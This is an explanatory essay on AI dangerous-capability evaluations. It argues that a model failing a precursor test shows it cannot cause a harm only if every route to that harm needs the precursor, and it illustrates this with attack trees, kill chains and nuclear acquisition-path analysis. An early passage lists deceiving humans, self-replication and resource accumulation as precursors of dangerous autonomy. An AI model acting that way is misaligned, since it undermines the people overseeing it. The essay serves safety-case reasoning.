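# Alternative attack routes and the limits of calling any one precursor necessary

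## Precursor tasks, alternative routes and the meaning of "necessary"

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or help someone cause it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Evaluators can rarely test for the harm itself, since they cannot release a virus to check whether a model's instructions work. Instead they use proxy tasks, which are safer or shorter tests that stand in for the real steps. They also watch for precursors, which are capabilities they expect a model to develop before the dangerous one. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) collected examples from the company policies of the time. Anthropic counted self-replication, resource accumulation, exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving humans among the simpler precursors of dangerous autonomy.

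*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators usually test models for dangerous capabilities. For an existing model, they work out how it could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and hold back release or further training if it succeeds. For future models, they also work out which precursors would come first, and if a model shows one, the developer stops until it has precautions in place. When a model fails the tasks, evaluators conclude, often implicitly, that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

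According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models, and established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. A model's failure on a precursor test appeals to people in that position because, if the harm really does depend on one step and the model cannot do that step, nobody has to measure anything else.

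### The basic inference

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm needs step X.
2. The model cannot do X.
3. So the model cannot bring about the harm.

A step is one thing an adversary must get done, whoever or whatever does it. The argument is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In this type of safety case, called an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do what the harm requires, even without safeguards.

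The evaluator's argument is logically valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door. If I can open it without violence only by using my key, then "I opened the door" implies "I used the key", and "I did not use the key" implies "I did not open the door". The evaluator's argument has the same form, with the harm in place of the open door and X in place of the key. It runs only one way. A model that can do X may still be far from causing the harm, because other steps remain.

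Any dispute therefore has to be about the premises. Evaluators have mostly worked on the second, that the model cannot do X, which they can test. The first, that the harm requires X, is a claim about the world, and a model's repeated failure at X is no evidence for it.

A route is a set of steps that together suffice for the harm. The first premise, that the harm needs X, is true only if X belongs to every route by which the actor in question could cause the harm. A single workable route without X makes the premise false, even if X belongs to the most likely route and to nine out of ten routes overall. Even a credible suspicion of such a route is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or unsupported. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about proxy tasks, where an unanticipated alternative path would undermine the test. They want developers to declare and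 justify their assumptions, including the assumption that precursors are necessary.

### Chains, paths and trees

A threat model describes who could cause a given harm, with what resources and by which steps. Several fields have their own way of writing one.

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into sub-goals, and those into smaller ones. The attacker must achieve all the sub-goals joined by AND, but needs only one of those joined by OR.

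A kill chain is a threat model that describes an attack as a fixed sequence of stages. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) sets out one for computer intrusions, with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and the intruder's actions on the target. In this model, the intruder must complete every stage (a logical AND), so "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process".

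In nuclear safeguards, an acquisition path is a sequence of activities by which a state could obtain weapons-usable material. *Development of a Safeguards approach* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency analyses the plausible paths for each state and sets technical objectives for the steps along them. In effect, a state needs only one of these paths but must complete every step on it.

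A threat model written as a chain makes every stage necessary by its format alone. Yet Hutchins and colleagues list email attachments, websites and USB drives as three common ways to deliver a malicious payload, and they note that an intruder may exploit users instead of a software flaw. Delivery may well be unavoidable for an intruder of the kind they describe, but using an email attachment is not. In their illustrative campaign, the intruder reuses his December exploit in March, packages and delivers it differently, and gets past the earlier detection. This is an example of substitution, in which an adversary switches to another route, or to another supplier of a step, when a defender closes the first. A test of whether a model can write convincing emails therefore covers only one branch of one stage.

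### A building with three routes

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) uses a small building to study whether an attack tree matches the system it describes. A safe is in Room 2. Door 1 leads from the street into Room 1, and Door 2 leads from Room 1 into Room 2. Both are locked. A camera in Room 1 watches Door 2, but anyone in the room can switch it off by hand. Room 2 also has a window. The thief starts outside and wants to reach the safe without the camera detecting him.

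The original example has three paths, but two differ only in whether the thief picks up the second key before or after he switches off the camera. A route is a set of steps, regardless of order, so those two count as one. The insider in route 2 below is not in the original.

- **Route 1:** get key 1, get key 2, switch the camera off.
- **Route 2:** have an insider open both doors, switch the camera off.
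- **Route 3:** climb in through the open window.

Each of these is a minimal attack, meaning a route that fails if any step is removed. The building's attack tree has an OR at the top with three branches, and an AND inside each of the first two.

Suppose an analyst has studied the doors carefully but hasn't checked the back of the building. She has found two routes for the thief, stealing keys and corrupting an employee. These are different crimes, but both end with someone switching off the camera, so she concludes that disabling the camera is necessary for the theft. She then tests whether this particular thief can disable it, finds that he can't, and reports that the safe is out of his reach.

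Then a colleague notices the window. Nothing about the thief or the camera has changed, and the test result was accurate, but the necessity claim was wrong from the beginning. It looked convincing because two dissimilar routes both required the same precursor. I think such claims usually go wrong this way, when the analyst finds a real bottleneck but only among the routes she examined.

She might answer that the window is normally shut, and cross off route 3. Pruning means removing a route from the threat model because it is redundant or because someone judges it implausible, and sometimes it is right. But Audinot and colleagues deliberately left the window's state unspecified because an analyst may be unable to predict it or may know too little about the building, and they want the analysis to account for that ignorance.

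### What people mean by "necessary"

People who call a precursor necessary may have any of three things in mind, and only one of them supports the inference.

A step can be necessary for one route without being necessary for every route. Key 1 is necessary for route 1 because a thief who takes that route can't get in without it. Pistillo and Stix define precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, without which an action is impossible. In their example, a thief needs locksmithing to get into a vault, and needs tool proficiency and hand-eye coordination to be a locksmith. But the thief needs locksmithing only if he has to pick the lock, and he can get in without it if he bribes a guard.

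A step is necessary for the harm if it belongs to every route by which a stated actor could cause the stated harm. This is what "necessary step" should mean, and the first premise requires this sense. No single step in the building example is necessary in this sense, but "camera off" and the open window together form a covering set, which is a set of steps such that every route contains at least one of them. A thief who can manage neither step has no available route.

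A capability may also simply tend to appear before the harmful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lambert, who attends seminars that always turn out to be good. Perhaps his contributions make them good, or perhaps he can tell in advance which ones will be good and contributes nothing. In the second case, his presence is evidence that a seminar will be good but doesn't make it good, so keeping him away would not make it worse.

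Correlated signals can be useful. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) attempts to predict when a capability will appear during training from an earlier signal. The signal combines activity in a precursor circuit with a graded measure of behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the calibrated interval for the capability's appearance ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the point in training at which the signal appeared. The paper does not claim to have shown that the method works on frontier models. It advises laboratories to measure their own interval and to recertify the method after any change to the training recipe that could shift the timing.

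That is sensible practice for a warning system, but it does not support the claim that the capability cannot arise another way. Much of the paper is about false alarms, where the signal appears and the capability does not follow. False alarms are a nuisance, but they are compatible with the precursor being necessary. An inability argument would fail if the capability appeared without the signal appearing first.

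### Mackie's condition

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described the structure behind all this in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), while trying to say what a cause is. He argued that when experts blame a house fire on an electrical short-circuit, they mean that the short-circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire. He called this an inus condition, after the initials. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, because a short-circuit somewhere else or an overturned lighted oil stove might have caused it. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place.

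In symbols, let A be the short-circuit, B the inflammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. Then ABC is a minimal sufficient condition for the fire: together the three are enough, and none of them is redundant. Other minimal sufficient conditions exist too, say DEF and GHI, and the full condition for the fire is "ABC or DEF or GHI", continued until the list is complete. A matters a great deal within ABC and not at all within DEF. A minimal attack is the same thing as one of Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions, so the building fits his formula directly:

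(key 1 AND key 2 AND camera off) OR (insider AND camera off) OR (open window)

"Camera off" and key 1 are both inus conditions of the theft, but neither is necessary for it. The camera is the better place to spend money because it appears in two of the three brackets, while key 1 appears in only one.

I suspect that most of the precursors people call necessary are of this kind, because the evidence for them comes from studying particular attacks. An expert explains how she would carry out an attack, or investigators reconstruct a past one, and some step turns out to be indispensable to that attack. Mackie's litmus example shows why such evidence is easy to get. If you dip blue litmus paper into a liquid and it turns red, and nothing else relevant changed, you have learned that the dipping was at least part of some sufficient condition. You may not be able to name the other parts, and you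 have learned nothing about what else turns litmus red. Mackie called such knowledge "gappy". A good case study can show in this way that a step matters, but showing that it is necessary requires an argument about every route, including routes nobody has described yet.

Mackie gives yellow fever as an example of such an argument. Infection with the virus is not sufficient for the disease, since some people are immune, but every sufficient condition for yellow fever includes it. The formula is "A and something, or A and something else", where A is infection with the virus. An evaluator who calls a precursor necessary is claiming that every route to the harm includes it, as in the yellow fever case. A reviewer should ask how she knows that there is no route without it, since some harms are like house fires, which can start in different ways.

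Mackie also discussed a case that complicates the second premise. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organization would have sent other members to do it. The crime did not depend on Smith and Jones, even though they committed it. Similarly, every route may require a certain step without requiring the model to perform it. A hired specialist, a second model or the user may supply that step while the model does the rest. The basic inference then shows only that the model cannot cause the harm alone. Evaluations tend to leave this gap, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most current assessments look at isolated models and that tests with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon.

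### Necessary for whom, with what, and when

In the front door example, the key is necessary only for opening the door *without violence*, a qualification that is easy to miss. Someone willing to force the door with a crowbar does not need a key.

Mackie used the term "causal field" for the background that such claims take for granted. The virus is a proper answer to the question of what causes influenza in human beings in general, but it doesn't explain why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill, because everyone in that field has been exposed. Whether a factor counts as a cause therefore depends on the field, and so does whether a step counts as necessary. For a threat model, the field includes at least the outcome, the actor, the resources and the date.

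All four matter in the building. If the thief doesn't mind being seen on camera, routes 1 and 2 no longer need "camera off" either. A cleaner who works in Room 2 every evening can walk past the camera without anyone treating it as an intrusion. A thief with a glass cutter can get in through a shut window. And if the owner bricks up the window next month, "camera off" will become necessary because both remaining routes include it.

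Developers already write some of these limits into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which a harm counts as "net new" only if nobody could currently cause it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" using existing tools but no frontier AI. The framework suggests using 2021 to decide which tools count as existing. This criterion concerns what AI adds to a harm, not whether a step is necessary, but a claim of necessity also needs to specify the scale, actor, cost and available tools, and too often it doesn't.

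In the building example, a defensible claim would be roughly that when the window is shut and barred, a thief with no business in the building and no tools beyond keys cannot reach the safe undetected unless somebody switches the camera off. This is longer than "the thief needs to disable the camera", but a reviewer can check it by looking at the window.

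## Writing the routes down and computing what they share

The format an analyst uses to write down a thief's possible routes affects which steps she finds necessary. A kill chain for the theft in the building example might have four stages: get through Door 1, switch off the camera, get through Door 2, and reach the safe. The thief can complete a stage in different ways, such as getting through Door 1 with a key or with an insider's help. But the chain can't represent the route through the window, which skips the first three stages.

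A plain list of routes can include the window, but it grows too long when attackers can combine steps freely. An attack tree holds the same information in less space by putting alternatives under an OR. In a graph, points stand for the attacker's possible situations and arrows for moves between them, so alternatives appear as separate paths to the same point. An analyst can use a list, a tree or a graph to compute which steps the routes share, but not a kill chain, which contains only one route.

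### Breaking one link of a kill chain

When Hutchins and colleagues wrote that one deficiency interrupts the whole process, they were describing the procedure US forces use to strike a target (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). They then adapted the idea to computer intrusions. A failure at one step holds up a military strike because the unit follows its own procedure, but intruders do not have to follow the procedure a defender drew up for them.

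The claim is correct for a single attempt that follows the listed stages. If a mail filter removes the malicious attachment, that attempt is over. The claim is also useful to defenders, who can go through the stages and plan how to detect or block the intruder at each one. But an inability argument has to cover the intruder's later attempts too, when he may switch techniques.

To fix this, the chain can be rewritten as a tree, with the stages joined by AND and the alternative techniques within each stage joined by OR. If each of the seven stages has five techniques and the attacker chooses one per stage, there are 5^7 = 78,125 routes, but the tree describes them with only 43 nodes (35 techniques, seven stages and the goal). Each stage's techniques are necessary as a class, because the attacker has to use one of them, but no single technique is necessary, because any of the other four would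 do the same job. Each technique appears in 15,625 of the routes, or one in five.

This matters for choosing tests. If an evaluator tests a model on one technique from each of the seven stages and the model fails every test, there are still 4^7 = 16,384 routes that use none of the techniques she tested. If she instead tests all five techniques of a single stage and the model fails them all, those five tests rule out every route the model could complete alone.

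The figure of 78,125 assumes that every technique works with every other, but often they don't work together. A payload built for an email attachment may not run from a USB drive, and the analyst should strike out such combinations. Doing so can change which steps are necessary. If only one of the five installation techniques worked with any of the payloads, an attacker on this tree would need that technique.

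Some attacks don't fit the stages at all. Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* criticizes the model for being entirely about malware and leaving out threats such as insiders, social engineering and remote access without a payload. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password has no weapon to build and perhaps nothing to install. Adding "stolen password" to the delivery techniques would not capture this, because the tree would still require him to build and install something. The tree needs a separate branch for this attack, under an OR above the AND of the seven stages. With that branch added, weaponization and installation are no longer necessary, even as classes.

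### What counts as a successful attack

To compute anything from a tree, an analyst needs an exact rule for when an attack succeeds. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *ATM*, a paper that introduces a logic for asking questions about attack trees, use the standard one. An attack is any set A of basic steps, whether or not it makes sense. The structure function f(v, A) equals 1 if attack A achieves node v, and 0 if it doesn't:

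- For a basic step v, f(v, A) = 1 when v is in A.
- For an OR node v, f(v, A) = 1 when at least one of its children has the value 1.
- For an AND node v, f(v, A) = 1 when all its children have the value 1.

The attack succeeds if the node at the top, the attacker's goal, gets the value 1.

*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gives a small example. To steal money from a bank, a robber must open the vault and enter the building, either by breaking in or by sneaking in. These three basic steps form eight possible sets, of which three succeed: opening the vault and breaking in, opening the vault and sneaking in, and all three steps together. Only the first two are minimal attacks, since a robber who does all three could leave out one of the two ways of entering. Both minimal attacks include opening the vault, so that step is necessary.

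Trees of this kind are *coherent*, which means that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail. An attack therefore succeeds exactly when it contains a minimal attack. To find the necessary steps, an analyst only needs to check which steps all the minimal attacks share, because any successful attack that omits step X contains a minimal attack that also omits X.

### Expanding the building's tree

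A procedure finds the minimal attacks by starting at the bottom of the tree and listing the ways to achieve each node. A basic step's list has one entry, the step itself. At an OR node, the procedure joins the children's lists into one. At an AND node, it takes one entry from each child's list, in every possible combination, and merges each combination into a single set. After every operation, it drops any set that contains another set on the same list.

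The building's three routes were already separate in the example. An analyst who goes through the building door by door would probably draw a different tree. She would ask how the thief could get through Door 1, then Door 2, and write "insider" under both.

| Node | How its list arises | Ways to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass Door 1 | key 1 OR insider | {key 1}, {insider} |
| Pass Door 2 | key 2 OR insider | {key 2}, {insider} |
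| Pass both doors, before dropping | Door 1 AND Door 2 | {key 1, key 2}, {key 1, insider}, {insider, key 2}, {insider} |
| Pass both doors, after dropping | remove supersets of {insider} | {key 1, key 2}, {insider} |
| Go in through the doors unseen | both doors AND camera off | {key 1, key 2, camera off}, {insider, camera off} |
| Reach the safe | doors OR open window | {key 1, key 2, camera off}, {insider, camera off}, {open window} |

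The last line holds the same three routes as before. Two sets were removed in earlier lines because a thief doesn't need a key if an insider opens both doors.

An analyst who forgets to drop supersets still finds the right necessary steps, since any step shared by all the smaller sets is also in the larger ones. But her other figures will be wrong. With the redundant sets left in, "camera off" appears in four out of five routes instead of the correct two out of three. Nicoletti and colleagues similarly criticize methods that build the list of attacks from the bottom up and leave non-optimal attacks in it, which distorts measures computed from the list.

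### Testing a step with one evaluation

An analyst can check whether a step X is necessary in a tree with 78,125 routes without listing them all. The analyst assumes the attacker can complete every step except X, then evaluates the tree once. X is necessary if and only if the attacker can't reach the goal.

This works because of coherence, which means that adding steps to a successful attack can't make it fail. If the goal fails when the attacker has everything but X, then no attack without X can succeed. Such an attack would use only steps the attacker already has, and the extra steps couldn't spoil it, so the goal would have succeeded. If the goal instead succeeds, the evaluation has produced an attack that doesn't use X.

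In the building example, we can test whether the thief needs to turn off the camera by setting "camera off" to 0 and every other precursor to 1. The branch through the doors then gets 0, but the window gets 1, so the OR at the top gets 1 and the thief doesn't need to turn off the camera. If the window is bricked up, the same test gives 0 at the top, which means he does need to turn it off.

The same test works on groups of steps. In the rewritten kill chain, the goal can still be reached when one delivery technique is withheld, because the OR above it has four others. Withholding all five makes the goal fail, so delivery is necessary as a class even though no single technique is.

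Testing all 35 techniques takes 35 passes over 43 nodes, or about 1,500 small checks. A general-purpose method can be much slower. ATM's procedure for checking a statement about all attacks goes through possible sets of steps until it finds a counterexample, and 35 steps make about 34 billion sets. Many other questions about attack trees are also hard. Dang and colleagues note that computing a measure such as the cheapest attack is NP-complete when branches share parts, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Shared parts don't slow the necessity test, because it evaluates each node only once per pass, however many branches use it.

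ATM offers two ways to check whether an attack step is necessary. In one example, an attacker wants to cut the communications of a CubeSat, a small and fairly cheap type of satellite. To check whether the attacker must exploit a misconfiguration, an analyst can write ∀(KR ⇒ LM), which means that every attack that kills the radio (KR) includes leveraging a misconfiguration (LM). Alternatively, she can set a step to 0 and check whether any attack still succeeds.

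One branch of that tree is small enough to check by hand. To get administrator access to the ground station's database, the attacker must gather information, phish for credentials, log in with them, and then exploit either a misconfiguration or a software vulnerability. If the analyst withholds the misconfiguration, the attacker can still use the vulnerability, so the misconfiguration isn't necessary. Phishing is necessary in this tree, because without it the attacker has no way to get the credentials. An attack on a real ground station might not need phishing, since the tree leaves out other possible sources of credentials, such as a password bought from a former employee.

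On a graph, the analyst deletes X and checks whether any path still leads from the start to the goal. If the points are the street, Room 1 and Room 2, deleting Room 1 still leaves the thief a path from the street to Room 2 through the window. If the window is bricked up, deleting Room 1 leaves no path, so he has to pass through Room 1.

Testing an action takes slightly more care, because the analyst must delete every arrow that stands for it. When an action requires several conditions at once (an AND), she must also include those conditions in the points. The thief's move into Room 2 depends on whether the camera is on, so "in Room 1, camera on" and "in Room 1, camera off" have to be different points. Each further yes-or-no fact, such as whether he has key 2, can double the number of points, which is a good reason to prefer a tree when many conditions must hold together.

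### Adding and removing routes

The analysis so far assumes a fixed set of routes, but in practice analysts keep finding new ones and ruling out old ones. If the set of necessary steps changes as a result, adding a route can only shrink it and removing a route can only enlarge it.

A step is necessary if every route includes it. Adding a route can therefore remove steps from the list of necessary steps but can never add one. A necessary step stays necessary only if the new route also includes it, and a step that some existing route avoids stays unnecessary because that route still exists. Removing a route can only lengthen the list or leave it unchanged, because the remaining routes still share every step they shared before, along with any step that only the removed route avoided.

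If N is the set of steps common to all the existing routes and r is the set of steps in a new route, the new common set is N ∩ r, which cannot be larger than N.

An analyst who starts with route 1 of the building has three necessary steps: key 1, key 2 and "camera off". Adding the insider route leaves only "camera off", and adding the window route leaves none. Whatever other routes the analyst adds, "camera off" becomes necessary again only if the window route is removed.

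Discovering one working route without X is enough to overturn the conclusion that X is necessary. As long as that route works, no later discovery can make X necessary again. The steps shared by every route on an incomplete list of working routes therefore include all the necessary ones, but may also include steps that an unlisted route avoids.

Mistakes about which routes to include are lopsided in the same way. An analyst who keeps a route that no real attacker could use may overlook a genuine bottleneck and spend money on unnecessary tests. If she leaves out a route that works, she may declare a harm out of reach when it isn't, which is worse for a safety case. In the extreme case, removing every route makes every step "necessary", because a statement about all routes is trivially true when there are none. A surprisingly long computed list of necessary steps is therefore a reason to check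 how many routes are left in the model.

Adding a sixth delivery technique to the rewritten kill chain creates another 15,625 routes. Delivery is still necessary, because the new technique also counts as delivery. But "delivery" now includes six techniques, so tests that covered the original five no longer cover the whole class.

### When an extra action spoils the attack

The one-evaluation test depends on coherence, but real actions can interfere with each other. Suppose the thief can smash the building's shut window, which sets off an alarm unless he has disabled it first. Testing whether he must disable the alarm means granting him every other action. He then has the keys, the insider and the camera, but he has also smashed the window, so the alarm rings and somebody detects him. The test therefore wrongly classifies disabling the alarm as necessary. A thief with an insider can leave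 the window alone, so he doesn't need to disable the alarm.

This error is serious because the evaluator would conclude that a model with no skill at disabling alarms is useless to thieves. Granting the thief every step and checking that he succeeds would not catch the error, because a thief who has completed every step has also disabled the alarm.

The trouble comes from reading each step as something the attacker *does*. If the steps are things he is *able* to do, an extra one seldom hurts, since he can leave it unused. The analyst then writes the alarm into the only route that sets it off, as "smash the window AND disable the alarm". When she withholds the ability to disable the alarm, that route fails, the insider's route succeeds, and the test gives the right answer. This reading also suits tests of AI models, which measure what a model can do. If she can't write interference between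 actions into the routes like this, she has to search for a successful attack without X, which may mean trying a great many combinations. The result about adding and removing routes holds in both cases, because it depends only on which steps are on which routes.

Ignoring the order of steps does less damage. An ordinary AND accepts its steps in any order, so a tree may include attacks that would fail because the thief takes the steps in the wrong order. Including these extra attacks can hide the fact that a step is necessary, but it cannot make an unnecessary step look necessary. Analysts who need the order can use a sequential AND, usually written SAND, which requires the sub-goals to be completed from left to right.

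An opponent who reacts is a more serious problem. In *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2022), the building has two street doors and a guard who can watch only one at a time. The thief has no sure way to get through Door 1 unseen, because the guard might stand there all night. The same is true of Door 2. But the thief can always get through one of the two doors unseen by waiting until the guard has picked a door and then using the other.

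Under the structure function, an OR of two failures is a failure. Here the thief cannot guarantee either goal separately, but he can guarantee achieving one or the other, because he chooses after seeing what the guard does. An evaluator makes this mistake by examining each branch separately, finding that a well-placed defender could stop the attacker on every one, and concluding that the attacker is stopped. The correct calculation looks for a strategy that wins against everything the guard might do, which takes more computation. Brihaye and colleagues prove that deciding whether the attacker has such a strategy is PSPACE-complete, whereas deciding whether some lucky sequence of events would let him in is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains harder problems than NP, though nobody has proved it.

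### Trees built from recorded cyberattacks

Records of real attacks might help show where the ANDs and ORs go. MITRE ATT&CK is a public knowledge base of techniques observed in real cyberattacks. It sorts about 600 techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing credentials, and it records which techniques attackers used in particular campaigns. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) built attack trees for all 23 of ATT&CK's campaigns against enterprise networks.

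They begin with a toy campaign in which the attackers used four techniques: phishing emails with attachments, phishing emails with links, a malicious image, and a password file. One tree joins all four by AND, which makes all four necessary. Another puts an OR over the two kinds of phishing, since either could have let the attackers in, so only the image and the password file are necessary. Both trees fit the record, which shows that the attackers used both kinds of phishing but not whether one would have been enough.

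For the real campaigns, the researchers made this choice explicit by building three versions of each tree. The "hard" version requires every recorded technique to succeed, while the "easy" version requires only one per tactic. The "default" version requires every high-level technique but lets the attacker choose among the recorded variants of each. They gave each tree a security index, the negative logarithm of the estimated probability of the most likely successful attack. A higher index means a less likely campaign. They estimated the probabilities from how often attackers used each technique for a given tactic across the recorded campaigns.

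The table gives the index for two espionage campaigns, Wocao and Dream Job, including versions that the researchers built by hand.

| Tree | Wocao | Dream Job |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24.51 | 26.48 |
| Default | 184.02 | 128.96 |
| Hard | 317.45 | 192.10 |
| Built by hand | 207.61 | 180.29 |

For Wocao, the choice of gates moves the index from about 25 to about 317. The scale is logarithmic, so the estimated probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. Wocao is rated the likelier campaign under the easy version but the less likely one under the other two. Across all 23 campaigns, switching from the hard to the easy version reverses the order of 50 of the 253 pairs, nearly 20 percent.

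Building the trees by hand did not remove the ambiguity. The hand-built Dream Job tree came close to the hard version, in which nearly everything the attackers did counts as required, while the hand-built Wocao tree came closest to the default. Nicoletti and colleagues acknowledge that they had expert-built trees for only two campaigns, and that ATT&CK contains observed attacks that became public, with no success rates for the techniques. The absolute numbers mean little, and they recommend using them only for comparisons.

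A technique can also appear necessary just because one campaign's record lists no alternative to it, and no choice of gates can fix this. The Dream Job tree has only one technique under lateral movement, the tactic of spreading from machine to machine: phishing sent from inside the victim's own network. With only one technique, AND and OR gates are equivalent, so internal phishing is necessary in all three versions of the tree. But the Wocao attackers spread by copying tools between machines and using Windows administrative shares. If the two campaigns are combined in one tree, with an OR between their ways of spreading, internal phishing is no longer necessary.

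The index becomes more stable as data accumulates. When the researchers recomputed it using only the earlier campaigns, the values typically moved by less than 10 percent, apart from large jumps while the dataset held just a handful of campaigns. They expect newly recorded campaigns to have little effect. The index is based on frequencies, and one more observation barely changes a frequency when there are already many. However, a single new campaign can still change which steps count as necessary. A step that appeared in all 23 campaigns would no longer count if an attacker managed without it in the 24th.

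## Finding the routes and estimating what has been missed

An analyst needs a list of routes to work out which steps they share, and a single missing route can make her answer wrong. She has to search for routes and estimate how many she has missed. She can work backward from the harm, collect past cases, ask a panel of experts, have a red team attack the system, or generate routes from a model of the system. Each method tends to leave out different routes, so it helps to use more than one.

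### Listing routes by hand

An analyst who works backward starts with the harm and asks what must be true just before it happens. In the building example, she starts in Room 2 and asks how anyone could get into it. She checks the walls and finds the window, which she might have missed if she had started in the street and gone in through Door 1.

This only works if she starts from the right harm. In the original example from Audinot and colleagues, the safe holds a confidential document. If the owner is worried about a rival reading it, the thief could instead photograph it while it lies on somebody's desk. An analyst who starts from "reach the safe" will not find that route, however carefully she works.

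Past cases show routes that have already worked. But they include only routes that someone has used and someone else has recorded, and the records are skewed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. People's estimates of how often each cause killed closely followed the coverage, with a correlation of about 0.70. The paper also cites Robert Kates's research on flood plains, where recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers worried about.

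Records of AI incidents have similar problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 22 experts at a workshop were concerned about selective reporting. Incident records also tend to lack detail about which tools or AI capabilities played a part. Common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it.

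Experts can describe routes that nobody has tried yet, but they often share the same training and know the same famous cases, so they will probably list mostly routes from their own field. According to Jackson and colleagues, few people have both deep knowledge of a field such as biology and enough understanding of AI, and experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. Some researchers have language models play the experts and estimate probabilities. One study that the workshop paper cites found that such models were biased toward well-represented contexts. If analysts used them to list routes, the same bias would presumably favour routes that are already well documented.

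A red team is a group that the owner asks to attack the system. A successful attack shows that the route works. But a red team has a deadline, may stop once it gets in, and follows rules that a criminal would ignore. A team testing the building probably wouldn't bribe a real employee, so the insider route would be missing from its report.

### Generating every path from a network

Nuclear safeguards analysts have automated part of this search. They have good reason to worry about missing routes, because inspectors failed to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the early 1990s. Listner, Canty and colleagues recount in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then extended its attention to activities outside the facilities that states declare.

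Their method starts from the IAEA's Physical Model, a formal description of the materials and processes a state could use to obtain weapons-usable material. The analysts turn it into a network in which points stand for forms of material and arrows stand for the processes that lead from one form to another. There are four kinds of arrow:

- diverting material from an existing facility
- misusing an existing facility
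- importing material without declaring it
- processing material in a clandestine facility

The analysts then adapt the network to a particular state. If the state has no enrichment plant, they delete the arrows for misusing one. They keep the arrows for clandestine enrichment in every state's network, because a state could always build a secret plant.

Next, experts grade each arrow on technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). The arrow's weight is the average of the three grades. Finally, a program runs a depth-first search. It follows arrows from the origin as far as they lead, goes back to the last junction, tries the next arrow there, and continues until it has tried them all. It collects every path that ends in weapons-usable material and sorts the paths by total weight.

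The program is especially good at finding combinations. Suppose a state needs two processes in a row and can carry out each in either a declared or a secret plant. An analyst may list only the all-declared and all-secret paths, but the search also returns the two that mix declared and secret plants.

Listner and colleagues keep the unattractive paths as well as the easiest one, because a state may have strategic reasons to choose a technically harder path. An analyst looking for necessary steps should do the same, since a step that appears in all of the ten easiest paths may be missing from the eleventh.

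Several groups have built software of this kind. In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) tested the method on an invented state. They entered the state's characteristics in a spreadsheet, and a program produced a ranked list of paths. Miller, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States described a prototype in *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)*. It also draws the nuclear fuel cycle as a network based on the Physical Model. Users can add everything the IAEA has learned about a state, and the tool helps them rank the plausible paths.

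The IAEA now has its own tool, described in *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026). The agency wanted its staff to plan safeguards more consistently from one state to the next. With Pathfinder, the group responsible for a state analyses its acquisition paths and applies the agency's goals for covering them in a standard way. The group sets a target for detecting each step, and the tool gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection work needed to meet those targets.

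These programs can find every path through a network, including combinations of arrows that nobody had considered, but they cannot add missing arrows or detect that any are missing. If a state invented a new enrichment process, a program would return the same list as before. It would also miss real routes if an analyst deleted the arrows for an enrichment plant because she wrongly believed the state had none. The IAEA limits its analysis to plausible paths, so someone has to decide what is plausible.

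Physics and chemistry limit the ways a state can make weapons-usable material, so a list of them can be nearly complete. Many feared harms from AI depend on software, persuasion and organizations, which have fewer such limits. Jackson and colleagues consider MITRE ATT&CK a good starting point for standard descriptions of attackers' steps in cybersecurity. They know of no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation, or for loss of control over AI systems.

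### Checking a tree against a model of the building

Analysts who draw an attack tree by hand can check it against a model of the system. Audinot and colleagues use a graph of the thief's possible situations and moves, and they compare two sets of paths at each node of the tree. Let R be the paths in the system that achieve the node's goal, and let L be the paths that fit the sub-goals the analyst has written under it. They define four properties a tree can have:

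| Property | Definition | Example of L in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | L and R share at least one path | Keys with the camera off, and keys with the camera left on |
| Under-Match | Every path in L is in R | Both door routes with the camera off, but no window |
| Over-Match | Every path in R is in L | All three routes, plus keys with the camera left on |
| Match | L and R are the same | Exactly the three routes |

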